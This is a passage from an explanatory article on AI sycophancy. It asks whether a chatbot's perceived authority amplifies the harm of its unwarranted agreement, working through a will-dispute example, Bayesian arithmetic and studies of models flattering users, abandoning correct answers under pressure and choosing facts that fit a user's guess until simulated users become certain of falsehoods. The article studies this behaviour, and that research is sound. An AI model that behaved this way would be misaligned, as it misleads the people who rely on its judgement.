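# Do people trust a chatbot's agreement too much? Perceived authority and the harm of AI validation

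## What would it mean for a chatbot's authority to multiply the harm of its agreement?

People ask chatbots about family quarrels as well as homework and code, and the replies often take the user's side. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the evidence warrants. In everyday English, a sycophant flatters people to get something from them. Most AI research drops this motive, as Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues note in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026), and treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output that results from training on human approval.

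A separate line of research concerns authority, meaning how far people defer to a source because they think it knows better than they do. The multiplier hypothesis is that perceived authority increases the effect of a chatbot's unwarranted agreement on what users believe and do. If this is true, "you're right" does more harm when the user considers the source knowledgeable and impartial than when they hold it in lower regard.

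Suppose a man's mother has died and left most of her estate to his sister. The mother changed her will in her last year, while the sister was living with her, and he believes his sister pressured her into it. He tells the story to a friend, posts it on a forum where strangers judge family disputes, and types it into a chatbot. The friend, the forum users and the chatbot all agree with him.

The friend, the forum readers and the chatbot have heard only the man's side, and none of them was in the house. The friend has at least met the sister, and the man knows that friends tend to be loyal. Forum readers can contradict one another in front of him. No one else sees his conversation with the chatbot. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of the differences between AI and human sycophancy.

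He holds a contested personal belief, meaning a belief about his own life that others involved would dispute and that the chatbot cannot check. It differs from the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, which anyone can look up. It also differs from a taste or a political opinion, because there is a fact about what the sister did.

### What counts as agreement

Agreement here means a reply that endorses the user's claim, judgment or action. The chatbot could give the man several replies that people loosely call supportive, but they commit it to different things. "Your sister pressured her" endorses his claim. "Cutting her off is the right decision" endorses an action. "You have always been a good judge of people" praises him, which can be sycophantic but doesn't endorse any claim about the will. "It must have hurt to learn this from a solicitor" acknowledges a feeling, and is equally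 true whether or not the sister did anything wrong.

A reply meant to acknowledge a feeling can easily endorse a claim as well. Du et al. give an example of what they call affective sycophancy, in which a user is furious at a colleague and the chatbot replies, "You're absolutely right to be that angry". This counts as agreement because it presupposes that the colleague did something to deserve the anger. "You sound furious" would acknowledge the anger without presupposing that it is deserved.

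A chatbot can also agree without saying so. If the man asks how to contest the will and the chatbot lists the steps without questioning whether there was any pressure, it has accepted his account. It can also side with a user while contradicting what he says. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told that they did what was right for them. They call this wider affirmation of a person's actions, perspectives and self-image social sycophancy.

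Researchers have not settled which of these behaviours the word sycophancy covers. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the definitions by whether a model's reply favours the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing and omission. A model's ranking can depend on the definition used. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether a model gives in when users dispute facts, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation in personal advice. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this confusion by coding each reply separately for what happens to the claim, whose authority the reply rests on, how the model treats the user socially, and what support it offers. The claim and the social treatment need separate codes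 because a model can apologise warmly and still keep its answer.

### Whose authority, and over what

Perceived epistemic authority is the degree to which a user believes a source knows better than they do, whether or not it does. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) surveys some accounts on which a source is an authority for someone whenever that person believes it is in a substantially better position to know, and others on which the source must actually be in that position. The multiplier hypothesis requires only that the user believes the source is better placed to know.

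Authority is also relative to a subject. In Jäger's example, a virologist is an authority on a pandemic but a layperson about plumbing. A person can have authority on a single point just by being well placed, like a caller from abroad who says the sun is shining there. In the dispute over the will, the sister is the best placed of anyone living, and the solicitor who drew it up may come next. The chatbot may know more than the man, his friend and the whole forum about how courts treat claims of undue pressure, but all it knows about what happened in the mother's house is what he typed.

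Because a chatbot is competent in law, a user can easily trust its judgement about a family it doesn't know. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) describe the general error as a fallacy of composition, in which people infer general competence from good performance on a narrow task. They also argue that seeming human is not enough to make people defer. Most people can think, but one would not ask most of them to calculate a drug dose. On their account, a human-like manner makes a chatbot something people could defer to, and the belief that it knows better gives them a reason to do so.

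Impartiality and knowledge are different qualities, and a source can have one without the other. The sister's lawyer, for example, may know a great deal and still be partisan. Sycophancy experiments usually measure only one part of perceived authority, perceived objectivity, which is how impartial a user thinks a source is. Cheng and colleagues include both qualities in the multiplier claim, writing that sycophancy's risks grow because users wrongly see machines as "more objective, expert, and authoritative than humans".

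### How agreement turns into harm

The harm done by unwarranted agreement depends on how often people receive it, how much weight they give it, and how bad the consequences are when they act on the resulting belief. According to the multiplier hypothesis, perceived authority increases the weight people give it.

The standard measure of weight comes from experiments in which people give an answer, hear advice and answer again. Weight on advice is the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the person moves:

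weight = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. The measure also works on probabilities. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, clinicians estimated a patient's chance of surviving two weeks, saw advice and estimated again. Suppose the man is 60 per cent sure his sister pressured their mother, and he takes the chatbot's reply to mean a probability of about 90 per cent. He ends at 66 per cent if he gives the reply a weight of 0.2, and at 72 per cent if he gives it a weight of 0.4.

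Suppose 100 men in his position are each 60 per cent sure, and each consults a chatbot once. In the baseline case, 40 of them receive unwarranted agreement and give it a weight of 0.2. The table shows the effect of doubling either the number of men who receive it or the weight they give it, if each man sends his sister an accusing letter once he is sure enough.

| | Men who receive agreement | Their belief afterwards | Letters, if it takes 70% to act | Letters, if it takes 65% to act |
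|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 66% | 0 | 40 |
| Frequency doubled | 80 | 66% | 0 | 80 |
| Weight doubled | 40 | 72% | 40 | 40 |

Doubling either the frequency or the weight raises the mean shift in belief across all 100 men from 2.4 points to 4.8, but the two changes affect behaviour differently. Doubling the frequency produces small shifts in more people, which matters when people are already close to acting. Doubling the weight shifts the same people further, which matters when only a large shift would make them act. Greater authority could therefore double the change in belief while multiplying harm by much more than two, or without increasing harm at all.

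The harm depends on whether the sister did pressure their mother. If she did, a letter may be a sensible first step. If she didn't, he may lose his relationship with his sister and spend a good deal on legal fees. The chatbot's agreement was equally unwarranted either way, because the chatbot had the same one-sided account to go on.

A mean weight can hide large differences in how people respond to advice, a point that *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* credits to Soll and Larrick. A mean of 0.2 might come from 40 men who each move a fifth of the way towards the chatbot's view, or from eight who adopt it fully and 32 who ignore it. In the second case, eight men send their letters even if the threshold for acting is 70 per cent.

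The weight also can't be calculated when the advice repeats the person's first answer, because the bottom of the fraction is zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions* explains that nobody can tell whether the person followed the advice or stuck to the original answer. A chatbot that echoes the man produces this situation. Experiments on agreement therefore tend to compare people who received agreement with people who received criticism, asking both groups how sure they are or what they intend to do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the 2026 article, participants rated how right or wrong their behaviour was on a seven-point scale. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves.

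### Three versions of the hypothesis

The claim that authority multiplies the effect of agreement is about a difference between differences. Suppose people who read criticism from a human adviser rate themselves 3 out of 7 on being in the right, and people who read agreement rate themselves 4. If the same two texts from an AI produce ratings of 3 and 5, the effect of agreement has doubled from one point to two. If they produce 3.5 and 4.5, the AI has raised both ratings, but the effect of agreement is still one point.

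Ratings of 2 and 4 would be harder to interpret. The gap would also have doubled, but only because the AI's criticism had a stronger effect than a person's; its agreement had no more effect than a person's. Adding a neutral reply for comparison would distinguish the two cases. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition in their 2026 experiments, and they report that participants often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

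Researchers commonly express such gaps as a standardised effect size. *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and *g* is the same quantity with a correction for small samples. A one-point gap on a scale where scores have a standard deviation of 2 gives a *d* of 0.5. Smaller effects take larger studies to detect. The 2025 preprint gives a target of 800 participants for detecting a *d* of 0.1 in a live-chat experiment. The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, which for a *d* of 0.1 takes about 1,570 people in each of two groups. Detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size, so a study can easily be large enough to detect an effect of agreement but too small to show whether authority multiplies it.

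The hypothesis has at least three versions, and evidence for one need not support the others.

**In version A, the same agreement moves people more when it comes from an AI than when it comes from a person.** The natural test is to keep a message's text the same and change only its source label, which is what researchers tell participants about who wrote it. Cheng and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2026. Participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or condemned their conduct. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, but AI systems had generated every reply.

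A larger effect of agreement under the AI label than under the human label would support version A. Effects of similar size would be evidence against it, provided the study could have detected a difference big enough to matter, and a larger effect under the human label would be stronger evidence against it. Comparing labels is a limited test because it leaves out whatever is distinctive in how chatbots write, and because "another person" in an experiment is a stranger, whereas the man's friend has known him for years. Even if version A is wrong, chatbots might still do more harm than people because they might agree more often.

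**In version B, people who see the AI as more authoritative are moved more by its agreement.** Perceived authority is a moderator here, meaning a measured trait or perception that goes with a stronger or weaker effect. Version B gains support if the chatbot's agreement shifts the men who think most highly of it furthest. A shift of about the same size whatever the men think of the chatbot would be evidence against it.

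The timing of the measurement matters because people who have just been told they are right may rate the chatbot as fair because they liked its answer. In that case, the agreement produced the authority. Asking them before they read the reply avoids this problem, but some people may still rate chatbots highly and shift their judgments a lot when one agrees with them because they are easy to persuade.

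**Version C is the claim that lowering an AI's perceived authority lowers its influence.** To test it, researchers have to change how some randomly chosen users see the chatbot, for instance by warning them that it has heard only one side or by showing them a record of its past mistakes. They then have to check whether these users think less of the chatbot and whether its agreement influences them less. If both are true, version C gains support. If users think less of the chatbot but its agreement influences them just as much, that is evidence against version C. If their opinion of the chatbot doesn't change, the experiment hasn't tested version C.

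Hedges, which limit how strongly or on what conditions a reply endorses a claim, are a less clean test. If the chatbot says, "If things happened as you describe, that sounds like pressure," the man may be less persuaded because he now thinks less of the chatbot, or because the claim itself is weaker.

One version can be true while another is false. Most people may rate a chatbot no higher than a friend on family matters, so that version A fails, while the chatbot strongly influences the few who revere it, as version B predicts. Version B could also hold only because persuadable people give high ratings. A warning would then lower the ratings without reducing the influence, and version C would be false. Version C matters most to a developer deciding what to do about the man and his sister. If it is false, teaching him to think less of the chatbot will not protect him, and the developer would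 have to change what the chatbot tells him.

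## How much should a chatbot's agreement count as evidence?

Whether the man in the will dispute gives a chatbot's agreement too much weight depends on how much weight it deserves. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, offers a way to work that out. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 50 per cent means odds of 1 to 1, and 75 per cent means odds of 3 to 1. The rule is:

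odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. When the evidence is a chatbot's agreement, this means:

likelihood ratio = chance of agreement if the claim is true ÷ chance of agreement if the claim is false

Suppose this time the man starts out 50 per cent sure that his sister pressured their mother. He thinks the chatbot agrees with 90 per cent of true claims like his and 30 per cent of false ones. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so when the chatbot agrees, his odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, and he is 75 per cent sure. Now suppose the chatbot really agrees with 80 per cent of false claims. The true ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, and he should be about 53 per cent sure. His reasoning was sound, but because he misjudged how often the chatbot agrees with false claims, he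 moved 25 points instead of about three.

Misplaced authority is the gap between the likelihood ratio a user assumes and the true one, here 3 against 1.125. The man's high trust would be justified if the chatbot really did reject 70 per cent of false claims, and someone who dismissed that chatbot's agreement as flattery would be trusting it too little. For a user who follows Bayes' rule, the multiplier hypothesis follows almost entirely from arithmetic, because the higher the ratio he assumes, the further the same agreement moves him. Real people may not reason this way.

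Knowledge and impartiality both affect the ratio. An expert on inheritance disputes who always sides with whoever is asking has a ratio of 1, so that expert's agreement provides no evidence. The man could therefore be right about how much the chatbot knows and still assume far too high a ratio because he overrates its impartiality.

A chatbot that agrees too readily can still be informative when it disagrees. If it agrees with 90 per cent of true claims and 80 per cent of false ones, it is twice as likely to disagree with a false claim as with a true one, so its disagreement halves the odds that a claim is true. A man who was 50 per cent confident in his claim should drop to 33 per cent if the chatbot disagrees, but rise only to about 53 per cent if it agrees.

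The chatbot has only his story to go on, so its reply can at most add general knowledge, such as how often parents change their wills after a child moves in, or point out a gap he missed in his reasoning.

### Where the ratio goes wrong

A chatbot's tendency to agree too easily is clearest when people with opposite views ask it the same question. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) opens with two conversations about intermittent fasting. One user hints that the evidence for it is strong, the other hints that it is a fad, and the assistant tells both that they are right.

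*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) similarly compared seven models' independent verdicts on forum posts about personal disputes with the replies the same models gave to a user. In all seven, the most common change was from a verdict that the user was at fault to one that the user was not.

This kind of shift can lower the ratio a lot, because it mostly adds agreement with users who are wrong. Suppose a model's independent verdicts favour the user in 90 per cent of cases where he is right and 30 per cent where he is wrong, but half of its unfavourable verdicts become favourable when it addresses him. Agreement then rises from 90 to 95 per cent when he is right and from 30 to 65 per cent when he is wrong. The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.46, so agreement should raise an undecided user's confidence that he is right to 59 per cent instead of 75.

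Making a model agree less often does not necessarily fix this. If a developer halves both rates, from 90 and 80 per cent to 45 and 40, the ratio is still 1.125. The model has to agree less with false claims while still agreeing with true ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found that this is hard to achieve. Methods that made models resist unsupported pressure from users often also made them less willing to revise an answer when users offered genuine evidence. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tested seven assistants on 600 multiple-choice questions and found that a model's willingness to change its answer did not show that it could tell good corrections from bad ones.

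Two models can switch to a user's view for different reasons. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave models arithmetic problems, had a scripted user assert the opposite answer, and asked again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work, and it gave up right answers about 17 points more often than wrong ones. On these problems, a change of answer was good evidence that the user was right when it came from Sonnet 4.6, but weak evidence that the user was wrong when it came from Haiku 4.5.

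Huang and Zhang could measure this because they knew the right answers. Nobody has a similar collection of family quarrels with known answers, so nobody can say what the true ratio is for the man's question, and the 80 per cent figure is only an illustration. He is in a worse position than someone who uses a chatbot for code, because a programmer can discover a bad answer when the program fails to run, while he may never find out whether the chatbot was right about his sister.

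### Asking again

The man might ask the chatbot his question three times, in separate chats, and get the same answer each time. If he treats the replies as independent evidence, he multiplies his odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and becomes about 96 per cent sure. With the true ratio, three independent agreements multiply the odds by only 1.42, which makes him about 59 per cent sure. He is now overconfident by 37 points, up from 22.

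Even 59 per cent is too high, because one model's replies to the same story are not independent. Even once we know whether the claim is true, one reply helps us predict the next. Huang and Zhang collected 21 answers from each model on each of 240 short moral scenarios. All 21 matched on 175 to 223 of the scenarios, depending on the model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility of Moral Judgment in Large Language Models*, also found that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 rarely changed their verdicts across repeated runs, although other models varied more.

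If the second and third replies are certain to match the first, three agreements are exactly as probable as one, with a 90 per cent chance if the claim is true and an 80 per cent chance if it is false. The ratio is still 1.125, so the man should stay at 53 per cent. Real replies vary a little, so the right figure is between 53 and 59 per cent. Asking again in the same chat adds even less evidence. Huang and Zhang found that models switched verdict less often with their earlier answer in the chat than they would have if each answer had been drawn afresh.

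### Examples chosen to fit the user's guess

So far we have treated the chatbot's reply as a bare verdict, but chatbots also supply examples, facts and arguments, which a user may take as separate evidence. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a sampling problem. A sycophantic source draws its examples as if the user's belief were true, whereas an unbiased source draws them from the actual world, whatever the user believes.

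They imagine a user who reasons perfectly but doesn't know about this bias. Her initial evidence gives her a degree of belief p(h) in each hypothesis h. She tells the chatbot one hypothesis, choosing each with probability p(h). If the chatbot ignores her choice and shows her examples drawn from the world, the hypothesis that best predicts the world gains on the others as she sees more examples. She then approaches the truth, as long as it is among the hypotheses she considers.

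If the chatbot instead draws an example d that fits the hypothesis she voiced, her average belief in h after one reply is:

average new belief in h = sum over all d of [p(d|h) × p(h) ÷ p(d)] × p(d) = p(h)

The part in square brackets is Bayes' rule. The p(d) inside the brackets is how often she expects to see the example d, and the p(d) outside is how often the chatbot supplies it. The two are equal because she voices each hypothesis with probability equal to her belief in it, and the chatbot then produces examples exactly as that hypothesis predicts. They therefore cancel, and the probabilities p(d|h) add up to 1 over all examples, leaving her original belief.

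In a version of the will dispute, the man is 70 per cent sure that his sister applied pressure. The chatbot can mention a detail that points towards pressure or one that points away from it. He thinks the incriminating detail has a 60 per cent chance of turning up if there was pressure and a 40 per cent chance if there wasn't. Since the chatbot follows whichever view he voices, he gets the incriminating detail 54 per cent of the time, and his confidence rises to about 78 per cent. Otherwise it falls to about 61 per cent. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, his confidence still averages 70 per cent.

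The average hides how each person's belief changes. Suppose 100 men are each 70 per cent sure that their sister is guilty, and each keeps asking the chatbot about the view he first voiced. About 70 will end up nearly certain that she is guilty and about 30 nearly certain that she is innocent, whatever she did. As a group they have learned nothing, but each feels he has investigated the matter and settled it. An unbiased source of details would have moved all 100 towards the truth.

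Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a puzzle adapted from one the psychologist Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. A natural first guess is narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and received another sequence from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each participant's chatbot had one of five sets of instructions.

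| Condition | What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Gave even-number sequences from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Gave sequences that fitted the rule but broke the guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praised the participant's thinking, with no instruction about sequences | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Gave sequences that fitted both the rule and the guess | 8.4% |
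| Default | Ran the task with no instruction about how to choose sequences | 5.9% |

People who got random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the default model. Between the first and third rounds, their confidence fell by 56.8 points, while confidence rose by 5.4 points among people who used the default model. It rose by 9.5 points with confirming sequences and fell by 20.6 with disconfirming ones. Most people in the random condition also failed to find the rule, but they had at least noticed that their guess was wrong.

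Batista and Griffiths predicted that people would find the rule less often with confirming sequences than with disconfirming ones, but the difference (8.4 against 14.1 per cent) was not statistically significant (p = .143). They also describe the default and confirming conditions as equivalent, but their test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, which is larger than the rate in either condition (5.9 and 8.4 per cent). Their finding about confidence is much firmer.

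The difference between random sequences and the default model also looks reliable, although more people dropped out of the random condition. About 16 per cent of that group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with under 2 per cent in the confirming condition. Even if a sixth of the random group had dropped out and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25 per cent.

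The disconfirming condition produced only about half as many discoveries as ignoring the user's guess, which suggests that contradicting users is a poor remedy for flattering them. Contradiction still selects evidence according to what the user believes. If the guess is "goes up by two", the chatbot might reply with 2-8-14. That refutes the guess but still fits "goes up by equal steps", which is also wrong. A random list is more likely to rule out several wrong guesses at once.

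The experiment shows that selected examples can create unearned confidence without any false statements, since every sequence fit the rule. Participants had good reason to think the chatbot knew the rule, but the experiment didn't test whether authority strengthens the effect, because no group received the same sequences from a source they trusted less. The puzzle was also abstract, and the median participant finished in under six minutes. Batista and Griffiths point out that political and social beliefs might be harder to shift, or easier if developers have trained models to avoid giving offence on those subjects.

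### A hundred rounds with a flatterer

The puzzle lasted three rounds, but some people talk to a chatbot for weeks. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates longer conversations to explain reports of users who became convinced of outlandish things. The simulated user wants to know which of two statements is true. In the will dispute, either the sister pressured the mother or she didn't, and in this example she didn't. The user starts by giving each statement a 50 per cent chance of being true. Each round has four steps.

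1. The user voices an opinion, choosing each side as often as she currently believes it. At 70 per cent sure of guilt, she says "guilty" seven times in ten.
2. The bot privately gathers two facts. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing the wrong way.
3. The bot picks what to report. If it is being impartial, it reports one of its two facts at random. If it is being sycophantic, it gives whatever reply will most increase the user's belief in the opinion she just voiced, whether or not the reply is true.
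4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the chance that the bot is sycophantic in any given round. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted the conversations in which the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the false statement at any point, and they call this outcome a catastrophic delusional spiral.

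The spiral comes from the feedback between what the user says and how the bot replies, not from any bias in the bot towards a particular conclusion. A naive user, who assumes that the bot is always impartial, multiplies her odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 with each reply. If she says "guilty" in the first round and a sycophantic bot agrees, her belief in guilt rises from 50 to 60 per cent, which makes her more likely to say "guilty" again. A second confirmation takes her to 69 per cent and a third to 77. The effect is stronger than in Batista and Griffiths' analysis because this bot always gives the most flattering reply available, while theirs draws a typical example. After one fully sycophantic reply, a user who starts at 60 per cent moves to 61.5 per cent on average, instead of staying at 60.

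A naive user who starts at 50 per cent confidence needs 12 more replies on one side than on the other to reach 99 per cent. With an impartial bot, fewer than 1 conversation in 100 reaches that level on the false side by chance. Chandra and colleagues found that this share rose with π, the bot's rate of sycophancy. The increase was already significant at π = 0.1, and half of all naive users became convinced of the falsehood when the bot was always sycophantic. A bot that made up random claims also misled users, but less often than the sycophantic bot at every rate above zero, so the harm came partly from matching the falsehoods to the user.

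Restricting the bot to true facts helped, but spirals still became more common as the sycophancy rate, π, rose, and the increase was again significant from 0.1. The settings show why. Suppose the user says "guilty" and the truth is "innocent". An impartial reply supports her 40 per cent of the time. A sycophantic reply supports her every time if the bot can fabricate, and 64 per cent of the time if it must choose between two true facts, because it then fails only when both facts point to the truth. Once more than half the replies support her, the conversation strengthens her false belief for as long as she keeps voicing it. The fabricating bot crosses that threshold at a sycophancy rate of about 17 per cent, and the truthful one at about 42 per cent. Below those rates, sycophancy still lengthens chance runs of supportive replies.

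It is hard to say how sycophantic real chatbots are on this scale. Chandra and colleagues put π at 50 to 70 per cent, citing the SycEval benchmark. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reported sycophantic behaviour in 58 per cent of cases across three models that are now old. But in three-quarters of those cases the model changed to a correct answer, and only 15 per cent of all cases ended in a wrong one. In the simulation, π is the chance that the bot ignores the truth altogether, so a benchmark figure from models that mostly changed their answers for the better cannot simply be used as a value for π.

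### Why mild flattery is harder to discount

Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows how a sycophantic bot picks its replies but doesn't know how often the bot is sycophantic. She starts by treating every sycophancy rate as equally likely, and in each round she revises her views of both the bot and the question.

This protected her a great deal. According to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, the charts for informed users only go up to 1.5 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for naive users. Spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but the rate declined from 0.6 upwards.

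Informed users did better with the more sycophantic bot because they could recognise its sycophancy. While a user is undecided, an impartial bot's replies match her stated opinion about half the time. A bot with a sycophancy rate of 90 per cent matches it about 95 per cent of the time, so she can detect the sycophancy within a dozen exchanges. At a rate of 10 per cent, the bot matches her opinion about 55 per cent of the time. Reliably distinguishing that from 50 per cent takes several hundred exchanges, and the simulated conversations lasted only 100.

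Once the informed user has identified a bot that flatters heavily, she gives its agreement almost no weight. If she knew that a fabricating bot was sycophantic 10 per cent of the time, each agreeing reply should multiply her odds by 1.39. At 50 per cent the figure is 1.14, and at 90 per cent it is 1.02. A disagreeing reply keeps its full ratio of 1.5 at every rate, because this bot only disagrees when it is being impartial. The naive user applies 1.5 to every reply, so she gives a bot that is sycophantic 90 per cent of the time a lot of misplaced authority, while the informed user soon gives it very little.

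A user can also easily mistake mild flattery for a sign that she is right. If replies keep supporting "guilty", the bot may be flattering her, or the sister may be guilty and the bot honest. The user could find out by arguing the other side and seeing whether the bot follows her. But in the simulation she voices each opinion in proportion to how strongly she believes it, so she argues the other side less often as she becomes surer.

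She is safe with a heavily flattering bot only in a limited sense. She learns to ignore it, which keeps her from false certainty but leaves her close to the 50 per cent she started from.

A sycophantic bot that only selected true facts led to spirals less often among informed users than among naive ones. Oddly, though, it misled informed users more often than a bot that fabricated facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection is harder to detect. That fits the numbers above, since a fabricating bot can match the user's opinion every time, while a truthful one sometimes has no suitable fact to offer.

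The paper's title overstates the danger to rational users. If a user reasons perfectly and understands everything about the bot except its sycophancy rate, she will rarely become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood. This can happen in at most about 1 conversation in 99, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she thought possible. Sycophancy can only concentrate these errors at the rates that are hardest to detect. The naive users who spiralled half the time also reasoned perfectly, but they were certain of something untrue about the bot. Chandra and colleagues are right that even a tiny increase matters when a billion people use chatbots, but most of the harm in their simulations comes from misplaced authority.

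In this model, teaching a user to doubt the bot's impartiality reduces the bot's influence, as version C of the multiplier hypothesis predicts. But this result follows from the assumption that the user is Bayesian. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became sceptical while others were content with it, so we need experiments to find out how real users respond to a warning.

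### What the models leave out

Neither model lets the user look anything up. The man could ring the solicitor, find his mother's letters or ask an aunt who visited the house, and any of these might be better evidence than a hundred rounds of chat. Whether he does so may depend on what the chatbot tells him. Cheng and Reshidi analyse users who check surprising answers more often than answers they expected. In their model, a company wants its chatbot to look as reliable on the user's topic as it does in its advertising. If users check all answers equally often, the company does best by making the chatbot exaggerate, because users take bold answers as a sign of good information. If the gap in checking is large enough, the company's best policy includes some sycophancy, because users are less likely to check answers close to what they already believe. The analysis is theoretical and includes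 no data on how people check. But if people do behave this way, they will mostly catch the chatbot's errors when it disagrees with them and rarely learn how often it agrees with false claims, which they need to know to set the ratio correctly.

The informed user also takes constant agreement as a sign of flattery, which real people may not do. Cheng and Reshidi cite work by Gentzkow and colleagues on people who judge a source's accuracy by whether it agrees with their own reasoning. If that reasoning is even slightly biased, they come to overtrust like-minded sources. Each agreement raises the ratio they assume for the next one, so the chatbot's misplaced authority grows during the conversation.

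Earlier models also leave out other people, as Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) point out in *Teacher Knows It Best*. They place simulated chatbot users in a social network, where each person's belief is also pulled towards those of their neighbours. When the neighbours all used the same sort of chatbot, the whole network stayed in the false belief. It moved to the truth when a small number of well-connected people learned the truth and kept moving towards it regardless of what others thought. Ghosh and colleagues assumed that steadfastness, so the failure of the ordinary neighbours is the more useful result. Friends who have heard only the man's account may do little to correct him, however many of them there are, while the aunt could do a good deal.

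The simulated bot also has no memory and decides afresh in each round whether to flatter, whereas real chatbots build on what they have already said. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions. They estimated that the chatbot's earlier messages influencing its later ones was the largest accumulated effect.

Finally, these users have no preference about whether the sister is innocent or guilty, while the man may be grieving and angry and may badly want to be right. That could make him more likely to believe agreement, or just more likely to come back for more of it. One set of experiments, described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, points towards the second possibility. Participants became more extreme and more certain mainly because of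 one-sided facts, and they enjoyed the conversation mainly because of validation.

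## Does a chatbot's agreement report what people collectively know?

People may give a chatbot's agreement a lot of weight partly because they think it speaks for everyone whose writing it learned from. The man in the will dispute may feel that his friend offers one person's opinion while the chatbot offers something like humanity's. If he is right, the chatbot's answer shouldn't depend on who is asking. His sister should get the same verdict on the same events, and neither of them should be able to change it by sounding more certain or by telling the chatbot more about themselves. Researchers have varied each of these factors, and the replies often change.

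### How training changes what a model says

Companies build chatbots in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. This teaches it what someone might plausibly write next, which can differ from what most informed people think. Prolific writers influence the model more than knowledgeable people who write little. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on example conversations that show how an assistant should answer. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of replies, and developers adjust the model to produce more replies like the preferred ones.

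Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, arguing that people like to hear that they are right. The evidence for this is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between replies. In the collection with the strongest tilt towards agreement, the preferred reply was more agreeable 35.5 per cent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 per cent of the time. In the one with the weakest tilt, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 per cent. The preference for agreement was often largest where the user's claim was valid. But in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares models, it was especially large for invalid claims about moral and interpersonal matters, a category close to the man's situation, with a gap of 23.4 points.

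Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. On the ELEPHANT benchmark, which covers personal advice, the models' sycophancy scores were 41 to 53 per cent after pre-training, about 75 to 84 per cent after instruction tuning on example conversations, and 74 to 87 per cent at the end of training. Most of the change therefore came from the example conversations. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote a sizeable share of those examples, so human ratings may have had an indirect influence.

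The models trained only on raw text validated people least, but they didn't reliably reflect human knowledge either. When a user disputed their correct answers to maths and medical questions, the models switched to wrong ones in 59 to 78 per cent of cases.

Developers can also introduce agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on such criteria agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained on the opposite criteria. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so the result shows how it can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

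### How often models side with the user

The best-known comparison between models and people is the first study in Cheng and colleagues' 2026 article. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice. Each request already had a human answer, either a newspaper-style columnist's reply or the highest-voted Reddit comment. Another model then labelled whether each answer endorsed what the person had done or planned to do.

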